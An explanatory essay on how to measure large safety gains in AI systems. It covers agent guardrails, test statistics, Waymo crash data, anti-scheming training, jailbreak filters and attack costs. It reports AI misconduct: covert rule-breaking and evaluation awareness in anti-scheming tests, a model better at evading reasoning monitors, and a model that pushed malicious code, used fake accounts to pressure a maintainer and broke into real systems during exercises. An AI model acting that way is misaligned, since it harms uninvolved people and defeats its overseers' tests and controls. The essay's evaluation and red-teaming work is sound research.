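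The researchers examined rules for three agents that each work in one field: an airline agent, a voice assistant for cars, and an assistant for medical records. After leaving out statements that weren't really rules or that the agent had no power to follow, they found that code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126, or 74%. For 95% of those 93, a simple check was enough, such as checking whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

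The last column of the table uses the coverage formula to show how many times safer the guardrails would make the system if every rule prevented an equal share of the risk.

| Agent | Rules | Enforceable in code | Factor if all rules mattered equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 5.7 |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 2.5 |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 3.8 |

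Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the guardrails. Without them, the agents had the rules in their instructions but still broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the agent, the model and whether the user was trying to cause a violation. Upgrading the airline agent from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut its violations from 52% of tasks to 20%. The guardrails reduced violations to zero by design, because the software rejected every action that broke a rule it enforced.

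The agents also did no worse at their tasks with the guardrails. With GPT-5, the car assistant completed 72% of its tasks with them and 59% without. The airline agent improved only from 68% to 70%, which could easily be chance. The researchers attribute these results to the error message that comes with a rejected action, which lets the agent try something else instead of finishing the task wrongly.

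The result of zero violations applies only to the rules enforced in code. If all 126 rules mattered equally, other safeguards would have to cut the risk from the remaining 33 by a factor of 26 to make the whole system a hundred times safer. But the rules don't matter equally. Some of the 33 concern the agent's tone, and breaking them is rarely dangerous. Others forbid it to invent information, and an invented allergy in a medical record could kill someone. The medical rules came mostly from language models rather than hospitals, so the share of them that code can enforce is only a rough guide.

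Code can't enforce rules that depend on common sense either, unless someone makes them more precise. For example, the airline's agent is allowed to offer compensation only if a customer explicitly asks for it, but a program can't reliably tell what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that the airline could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code could enforce that rule, but it would annoy customers who don't know about it.

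A correct guardrail can also fail if it receives false information. Some checks in the experiment required the agent to supply the customer's identity. An agent could pass such a check by giving the ticket owner's identity instead of the caller's, so an airline would do better to take the identity directly from its login system.

Narrow tools are the easiest to restrict in this way. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, only seven contained rules precise enough to check. Five of those seven had rules that covered an agent's work as a whole rather than single tasks, and all five were about agents with a limited field. An airline can list what its ticket agent must never do, but a complete list would be far harder to write for an agent that can use any program on a computer.

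### Paying for safety where it matters most

Even a company that knows how to make its agents much safer may decide that it costs too much. If it makes every action a hundred times more expensive, a less careful competitor will take its customers. Ozzie Gooen, who proposed building complex systems from very reliable parts, answers this objection in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*. He argues that the company doesn't need to pay the extra cost on every action. If it spends a hundred times as much on 0.1% of its actions and the usual amount on the rest, the total cost is:

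0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

Costs would therefore rise by about 10%. The extra money could pay for more checks while the agent works, or for a separate model that experts have examined more thoroughly. Gooen expects a market for such expensive, reliable agents, much as companies already use different models for easy and difficult tasks.

The company would need to know which actions are dangerous. Some are fairly obvious, such as changes to a large company's main database or decisions about how to train a new AI model. Gooen also suggests arranging work so that the danger is concentrated in a few places. Companies already do this with money, by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and having everyone else send them requests.

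The cost depends on how many actions need the expensive treatment. If 1% of actions need it, costs roughly double, and if 10% do, costs rise almost elevenfold. The benefit depends on how much of the risk these actions account for. If the 0.1% of actions given the expensive treatment account for 90% of the risk, even perfect treatment reduces the total risk only tenfold. For a hundredfold reduction, those actions would have to account for at least 99% of the risk, and the company would have to recognise nearly all of them. A company that overlooked dangerous actions accounting for 5% of the risk could reduce the total at most twentyfold.

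Gooen accepts that risk might be spread too widely for his plan to work, though he doesn't expect it to be. Risk is probably more concentrated for some harms than for others. An agent that empties a bank account has to make a payment, and the company can check payments with great care. A chatbot may worsen a user's depression over hundreds of messages, none of which looks dangerous.

Software is somewhere in between. An agent could add a security hole in any of thousands of ordinary edits, but the hole harms customers only after the company releases the program. The company could therefore save its most expensive checks for the release. Those checks would have to find the hole among all the edits, and some holes are very hard to see even for an expert looking for them.

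## How many tests does it take to show a hundredfold reduction?

The most direct way to measure how much a safeguard helps is to test the system and count its failures. But a safeguard that works makes failures rare, and measuring the rate of rare failures takes many tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tool fails with probability p on each use, and one use doesn't affect another. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that fails once in 100 uses has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, but only a 5% chance of passing 300. So if a tool passes 300 in a row, we can be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 100 uses.

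A confidence bound makes this precise. It is a limit computed from test results by a method that errs no more often than a stated rate. For 95% confidence, we look for the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ almost equals e^(−np), so np must equal the natural logarithm of 20, which is very nearly 3. This gives the rule of three:

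95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The confidence level describes the test method, not the particular tool. At 95% confidence, a tool that fails more often than its makers claim has at most a one in twenty chance of passing the test.

A hundredfold reduction means a failure rate of one hundredth of the baseline rate, so the number of tests without failure is:

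tests needed ≈ 300 ÷ baseline failure rate

If the hospital's old prescription tool gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, the new one has to read 300,000 prescriptions without getting a dose wrong. At 10,000 prescriptions a year, that is 30 years of ordinary use. A computer could run through 300,000 old prescriptions in a few days, but someone has to know the right dose for each. At a minute per answer, a pharmacist would need 5,000 hours to check them all, or about three years of full-time work.

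The worse the baseline, the fewer tests it takes to show a hundredfold reduction. If the baseline fails once in 10 uses, 3,000 tests are enough, but if it fails once in 100,000, it takes 30 million. This gives suppliers a second reason to choose a poor baseline, besides making the gain look larger.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble a random sample of real uses. Reading the same 1,000 prescriptions 300 times would provide much less evidence than reading 300,000 different ones. The mix of cases matters too. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that tells cats from dogs and recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the correct figure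 is 90.7%. Either tester could have got this figure by weighting the results to match the real mix.

### Good tools often fail the test

A tool that only just meets the claim will almost certainly fail this test. If the new prescription tool gets one dose in 100,000 wrong, it will average three mistakes in 300,000 tests and has a 5% chance of making none. A tool with half that error rate has a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance.

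To have an 80% chance of passing, the tool's expected number of failures must be no more than 0.223, because e^(−0.223) is 0.8. At the claimed failure rate, the expected number is 3, which is about 13 times as many. The tool's failure rate must therefore be about 13 times lower than its makers claim, or roughly 1,300 times lower than the old tool's. If it is exactly a hundred times lower than the old tool's, the makers have an 80% chance of passing only if they claim about a sevenfold reduction, which takes 22,000 tests.

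The makers can improve their chances of passing by planning a longer test that allows some failures. They choose the length so that a tool that only just meets the claim would have a 5% chance of producing that many failures or fewer. The table gives these lengths for a claim of one failure in 100,000.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | How many times better than the claim the tool must be for an 80% chance of passing |
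|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 13 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1,050,000 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1,700,000 | 2.1 |

The makers have to choose a row before they start testing. Suppose they plan to allow no failures, see one, and then increase the number of tests to 474,000 so that one failure is allowed. A tool that only just meets the claim would then have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If they kept adding tests after each failure, the chance would rise further.

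### When the baseline is uncertain

So far we have assumed that we know the old tool's failure rate exactly. Suppose instead that the hospital has seen only three wrong doses in 3,000 prescriptions. The best estimate is still one in 1,000, but the true rate could easily be half that. The new tool's failure rate would then also have to be half as high to achieve the same factor of reduction.

We can allow for this by supposing that the new tool is exactly a hundred times safer. The old tool's 3,000 uses then carry as much risk as 300,000 uses of the new one. If the new tool goes through n tests, the probability that any given failure came from the old tool is 300,000 ÷ (300,000 + n). The probability that all three did is the cube of that, which falls to 5% when n is about 514,000.

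The new tool would need 349,000 tests if the old one had failed ten times in 10,000 uses, but 1.9 million if it had failed once in 1,000. Another 7,000 tests of the old tool could save about 165,000 tests of the new one. It makes sense to measure the old tool's failure rate carefully first, because a high failure rate takes fewer tests to estimate.

More data won't remove every doubt about a baseline. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, discusses this problem for self-driving cars, where the baseline is human drivers. The official figures miss perhaps a quarter of injuries. This baseline also changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car a hundred times safer than drivers in 1994 would be only 63 times safer than drivers in 2013.

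### Rates too low to test

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same arithmetic, showing a hundredfold reduction in deaths would take 27.5 billion miles and about 1,250 years. In practice, companies have built up their safety records by carrying passengers, so the public takes part in the test.

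Small improvements are also hard to show, because the two rates being compared are close together. Cars that were 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that they were safer at all. Cars that were 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

These last figures rely on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the figure of 11 billion miles, because the cars would kill about 99 people over that distance, but it is a serious problem for large improvements. For cars that were 90% safer, the same formula gives about 70 million miles, although even cars that killed no one would have to drive 275 million. Anyone testing a hundredfold claim should use the exact method, because there will be few failures.

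Software engineers had reached similar conclusions decades earlier. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight-control program with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

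Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the program kept improving at the same pace, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

They did find an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can reach the same target in 16 days. Many narrow AI tools have some of this advantage, since a computer can test them much faster than people use them. But the time per test, as Butler and Finelli point out, includes deciding whether the answer was right, and for AI tools that is often the slow part.

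Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through degrees of belief. They imagined an observer who starts with no idea how often a program fails and then watches it run for t hours without failure. For this observer:

probability of a further s hours without failure = t ÷ (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To be 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours, it must already have run for 19,000 without failure. Someone who needs even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, must be almost convinced before the test that the system is that reliable.

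Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a bug fix can introduce a new and worse fault, so engineers have to run the fixed program for a long time before they can trust it as much as they trusted the old one. This is a problem for AI companies, which update their models often. Retraining a model to correct one mistake can change its behaviour elsewhere, so 300,000 successful tests of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

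In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. They were replying to readers who thought the earlier paper had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, so doubts about the test itself had become more important, including whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted.

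For a narrow tool with a baseline of one failure in 1,000 uses, showing a hundredfold reduction takes many tests but is feasible. Testing alone can't show such a reduction for a catastrophe that should happen less than once in a billion hours. Several methods could reduce the number of tests, but each relies on an extra assumption.

### Testing where failures are likely

Most tests of a good system reveal little because nothing was likely to go wrong. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, describe this as the "curse of rarity". Importance sampling is a standard remedy. Testers choose dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, and then correct for this by giving each failure a weight:

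weight of a failure = how common the situation is in use ÷ how common it is in the tests

If children's prescriptions make up 1% of a hospital's work but half the tests, each wrong dose for a child counts as one fiftieth of a failure. Adding up the weights of all the failures and dividing by the total number of tests gives an estimate of the real failure rate.

If the testers knew that only children's prescriptions could go wrong, they could test only those. An overall rate of one wrong dose in 100,000 prescriptions would then mean a rate of one in 1,000 for children's prescriptions, so the testers would need 3,000 tests instead of 300,000.

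But they have to be right about where the failures are. If the tool also got one adult dose in 10,000 wrong, it would fail about ten times as often as claimed, and the 3,000 tests would never detect it. To show that the tool gets fewer than one adult dose in 100,000 wrong, as the claim requires, they would have to test about 300,000 adult prescriptions, which would eliminate the saving in tests.

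Engineers can speed up road tests in the same way by simulating traffic in which other drivers brake suddenly or cut in much more often than real ones do. If sudden braking is a thousand times as common in the simulation, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. An accurate result requires knowing how common sudden braking is on real roads. If it is twice as common as the engineers assumed, it will cause twice as many crashes as they predicted.

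A simulator can also leave out a danger, such as a ladder falling off a lorry. He and colleagues warn that simulations may underestimate risk because both the simulated vehicle and its surroundings differ from the real ones. Some of these errors may cancel out when engineers compare two systems in the same simulator. They won't if the engineers also used the simulator to improve the new system, because it may then perform better in the simulator than on real roads.

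### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether the system failed, but knowing how close it came to failing also helps. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to use this information for language models. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and grant it once. The researchers call the proportion of harmful answers to a request its elicitation probability. They can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

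Their method is based on how these probabilities grow among the most dangerous requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 succeeds once in 100 million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 will succeed once in 100 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 once in 10. A company could then expect harmful answers at large scale even though its test of 1,000 requests produced none.

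If p is the elicitation probability of the worst of n requests, then −log(−log p) rises linearly with log n. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest values in their test. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes, and one of these produces such a line. But the theory doesn't guarantee that a test of 1,000 requests reaches far enough into the tail.

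To check the forecasts, they generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used up to 1,000 of these to predict the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the combinations they tried.

The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, were too low in 72%. Low forecasts are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

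In most of these experiments, the researchers predicted the probability of one harmful sentence. In a smaller one, they generated whole answers and checked each for a key piece of information, such as an ingredient. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten helps a company judge whether a danger is remote or close, but it is much less useful for showing a hundredfold reduction. If the forecast is right for the old model and ten times too low for the new one, a tenfold reduction will look like a hundredfold one. The method also does not give a confidence bound, and Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift. Attackers change their requests when they see what works, so their worst request may be much worse than forecast.

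### Splitting a task into milestones

Some harms happen only if a system gets through several stages. If an agent has a one in ten chance of passing each of four stages, its chance of passing all four is one in 10,000. Testers can estimate the chance of passing each stage from a few dozen trials, then multiply the results. Engineers have long used this idea, called multilevel splitting, to estimate the probability of rare events.

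Researchers at Google DeepMind applied it to AI agents in 2024 to test whether they could do something dangerous, such as acquire resources for themselves. They divided each task into milestones and prepared a starting point for each one, so that an agent could attempt it as if it had already passed the earlier ones. Failure is the reassuring result in these tests. On one task with four milestones, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten trials at every milestone.

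*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates from those 40 failures that the chance of success at each milestone is at most 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence, if the chance is the same at all four. The chance of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. Showing this directly would take about 61,000 attempts at the whole task, all of them failures.

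But an agent in the real world can keep trying, and its chance of eventually succeeding depends on what it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a milestone as one attempt and ask how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, there are B − 3 places where such a run could start, so:

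probability of finishing ≤ (B − 3) × 0.088⁴

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact calculation by computer extends the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, however many failures come between them. The same 40 failed trials then cover only 10 attempts. Its chance of finishing could be 0.8% after 10 attempts and 1.2% after 11. After 50, it could be about 65%, compared with less than 0.3% for an agent that must always start again.

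Many tasks are in between, with checkpoints that save progress at only some milestones. In long campaigns, the number of tests needed depends heavily on how much progress is saved. To show that an agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-milestone task in a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failed trials if every failure erased all progress, and about 16 million if none did.

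These calculations assume that an agent in use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests don't check this assumption. An agent might learn from its failures, reach a milestone in a better position than the one the testers prepared, or find a route that avoids the milestones. They cite earlier research which found that milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete the whole task.

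Successes can also have a common cause. Suppose that in one run in ten the agent finds a strategy that gets it through all four milestones, and that it otherwise fails at all of them. Each milestone, tested separately, would show a 10% success rate. Multiplying the four rates gives an estimate of one in 10,000, but the agent would finish the task one time in ten.

The same problem affects safeguards in sequence, and tests can miss it. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and would most likely never see a joint failure.

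For milestones, the testers should at least find out what the agent keeps after a failed attempt. A coding agent usually saves its files and notes, and can use them in its next attempt. Unless its computer is wiped after every failure, the limit of 10 attempts is a better guide than 169.

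## What reductions have been measured in real AI systems?

Several AI systems have become many times safer by some measure, but nobody has yet shown a hundredfold reduction in actual harm. The best evidence comes from driverless taxis, which have covered enough miles for a fairly precise comparison with human drivers. Most other figures come from tests, and many measure something other than harm, such as how many attacks get past a filter or how much money an attacker has to spend.

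### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi does only one kind of job, but it works with a lot of autonomy and could easily kill someone. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, publishes its crash record and compares it with the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Factor | 95% range |
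|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 19 | 7 to 94 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 5.6 | 4.8 to 6.5 |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 5.5 | 4.4 to 6.9 |

The counts can be calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges include chance variation in Waymo's crash numbers but not uncertainty in the human rate.

The factor of 19 is based on only three crashes, so its range is wide. If the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, they would have had 0.58 serious crashes on average, and the chance of three or more would have been about 2%. So they are probably not a hundred times safer, even for serious injuries. By the rule of three, showing a hundredfold reduction would take about 1.4 billion miles with no serious-injury crashes.

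Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. At intersections they had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404, a 27-fold reduction. They injured pedestrians in 7 crashes instead of 93. But they still had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. Those 88 make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and they would limit the overall reduction to about 12-fold even if the cars had avoided all the others. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so better driving by its cars may not prevent all of them.

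A longer record has made the result more certain but not much larger. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles and gives the reduction in injury crashes as 80%. The figure is now 82%, over 38 times the distance. The earlier comparison also found 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, a factor of only 2.2, so the gain is smaller when minor crashes are included.

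Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other companies' cars. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as the average human driver.

### Which human drivers?

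Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right baseline for asking how the cars change road safety today. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a different baseline, but Waymo says no public data are good enough for a comparison with taxis or human ride-hailing services.

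The effect of newer cars is easier to adjust for. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. This is a 10-fold reduction compared with recent models and a 12.5-fold reduction compared with drivers in general, so vehicle age explains little of the gain.

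The factor varies more by location. For crashes with any injury, it is about 10 in San Francisco but only 2.9 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates in the two cities are fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so most of the difference between the factors comes from the human baseline. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its taxis drive most, and it leaves out freeways. It does not adjust for time of day, though human drivers crash more often late at night.

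Another dispute is over crashes that are not reported to the police. An estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally go unreported, and Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in crashes with any injury would fall from a factor of 5.6 to 3.8. Some adjustment is reasonable because Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, but the share of human crashes that go unreported in its cities may differ from the national average. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

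Critics can also make the opposite mistake and understate the reduction by dividing the number of crashes by the miles all vehicles drive. An average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so this calculation gives a human rate that is too low to compare with the rate for individual Waymo cars. It would reduce the factor of 5.6 to about 3.1.

Another objection is that a taxi on its way to a customer has no passenger to hurt, which could lower the number of injury crashes without making the driving safer. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opens have fallen by almost the same proportion as injury crashes, and that its airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard. The reply is convincing, though empty trips could still account for some of the fall in injury crashes.

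*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem of human mileage by comparing only the mix of crash types. (ADS stands for automated driving system.) It includes every company that reports crashes under the federal rules. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, they should make up a smaller share of the total. The paper finds that the results of this approach agree in direction with Waymo's. But the mix of crash types doesn't show how often cars crash, so the paper supports the pattern of Waymo's results without confirming the size of the reduction.

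Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for the result to be statistically significant. Its results also cover the whole service, including remote staff who give the cars extra information in confusing situations. A company that used the same software without the staff, or on snowy roads, could not assume the same reduction.

### Training against covert behaviour

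Researchers have measured larger reductions in language models, though under much more artificial conditions. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason, before acting, about written rules against deceiving people. This was meant to prevent covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user.

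The researchers tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed from those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% with OpenAI's o3, a factor of about 32, and from 8.7% to 0.3% with the smaller o4-mini, a factor of 29. Each model was compared with itself before the training, which is a fair way to judge a training method. But the tests gave the models opportunities to misbehave, so the rates don't estimate how often the models deceive ordinary users. They also count trivial and disastrous deceptions equally.

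More seriously, the researchers could not rule out that covert actions fell partly because the models suspected they were being tested. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the experiments indicated that this evaluation awareness made covert actions rarer.

Test recognition could have a large effect on the measured reduction. Suppose, as an illustration, that o3 never recognised a test before the training, but afterwards recognised 90% of them and always behaved well when it did. A measured rate of 0.4% would then mean that it misbehaved in 4% of the tests it failed to recognise. In real use, with no test to recognise, the training would have made it only about three times safer instead of 32 times.

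Nobody knows the true share, partly because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The original study shows that awareness of being tested affects behaviour, but not how much of the thirtyfold drop would persist outside the tests. It does not establish the firmer claim in *Institutional AI* (2026) that such training taught models to scheme more carefully when they think they are in real use.

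Newer models still have this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety document for its new models, in which OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also reported that the model scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. If the new model recognises more of the tests, the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

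### Filters and the requests they refuse

A filter can reduce harm even if the model behind it would otherwise cause it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that check each request and each answer and block those that look dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on artificial examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

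The researchers first built a strict prototype and invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets harmful answers to nearly all the questions in a field. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had submitted a technique that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a commercial chatbot.

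Sharma and colleagues ran automated tests of a second, practical version of the filters, using attacks that included kinds not included in its training. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and under 5% of the time with the filters, a reduction of at least 17-fold. The filters increased the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by about 24%.

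The strict prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but it was a different filter that refused almost nothing. The prototype also reduced successful attacks by a larger factor. On a sample of messages from the human attackers, it cut successes from 14% to 0.5%, or 28-fold. A filter's reduction factor means little without its refusal rate, since a filter that refused every request would let no attack through.

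Even a correct figure for the reduction in individual harmful answers does not measure the reduction in harm. Sharma and colleagues suggest that harm could fall by much more, because someone carrying out a complicated process needs many correct answers. In a calculation they offer only as an illustration, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. But attackers can try again after a refusal, and a technique that works at one step may work at the rest.

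In January 2026, Anthropic reported on a successor filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Here a serious flaw means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Attackers found 13 such flaws in 695,000 attempts on the older type of filter and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one, a rate 3.7 times lower.

With only one flaw in the second group, that factor is very uncertain. If the two filters were equally weak, a result at least this good for the new one would happen about 15% of the time. A 95% range for the factor runs from 0.6, meaning the new filter is worse, to about 160. The filters also protected different models, and the rewards for attackers and the test questions had changed.

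The evidence that the successor is cheaper to run and refuses fewer requests is much stronger. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it refused 0.05% of requests, compared with the 0.38% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the 2025 system. A recent version of the older design had already brought the rate down to 0.073%, which means much of the improvement came from better tuning. The successor added about a twenty-eighth as much to the cost of running the model as the older design did.

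All these results depend on who was attacking. Cunningham and colleagues mention an intermediate version that the paid volunteers tested without finding a technique that drew out nearly full detail on every question. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, announced an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems. As attackers improve, a filter can become much less safe even if its error rate on an old set of attacks stays the same.

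### The price of an attack

Another measure of a safeguard is how much it costs to defeat. The research organisation FAR.AI measured this for four leading models in July 2026, using the same set of automated attacks on each. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or computer hacking.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it cost $58 to find a universal attack on Grok 4.5, meaning one that worked in every field tested. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000. By that estimate, the best-defended models were over 240 times as expensive to defeat as the worst.

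This hundredfold difference is in cost, and its effect on risk depends on what attackers can afford. If half of would-be attackers could spend $20,000, raising the price from $58 to $14,000 would stop at most the other half, so the number of successful attackers might fall by a factor of two. Attackers can also share a technique once somebody has paid to find it.

Attackers can also choose a different model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so public safety depends heavily on the weakest capable model available. A company that makes its own model 240 times harder to defeat may only send attackers to a competitor.

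The comparison has an advantage over most companies' figures, because an outside organisation tested every model under the same conditions. But it assumed an attacker with little skill, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal attacks found about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks and describes the ranking as a minimum standard, so passing does not show that a model is secure.

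In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk at the end of 2025, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to defeat some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, a 42-fold gain. Testers still defeated every system they tried. A seven-hour delay may discourage casual attackers, but a determined criminal could still succeed in less than one working day.

### Replays of real incidents

Agents can also do harm without anyone attacking them. In July 2026 AISI was testing how well several models could hack into computer systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the tests deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off some safety filters. Some agents then acted against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

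Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI's researchers then replayed the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in versions where it said, if the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

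Anthropic separately investigated four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. For the investigation, it built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, a roughly 2.7-fold reduction.

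Even this modest gain may not carry over to real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better after the July incident. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being evaluated. If they recognised the evaluation, the gain could disappear when they are not being watched.

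Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks its victims are imaginary might attack them in a simulation but leave real people alone. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how worrying the 30% is.

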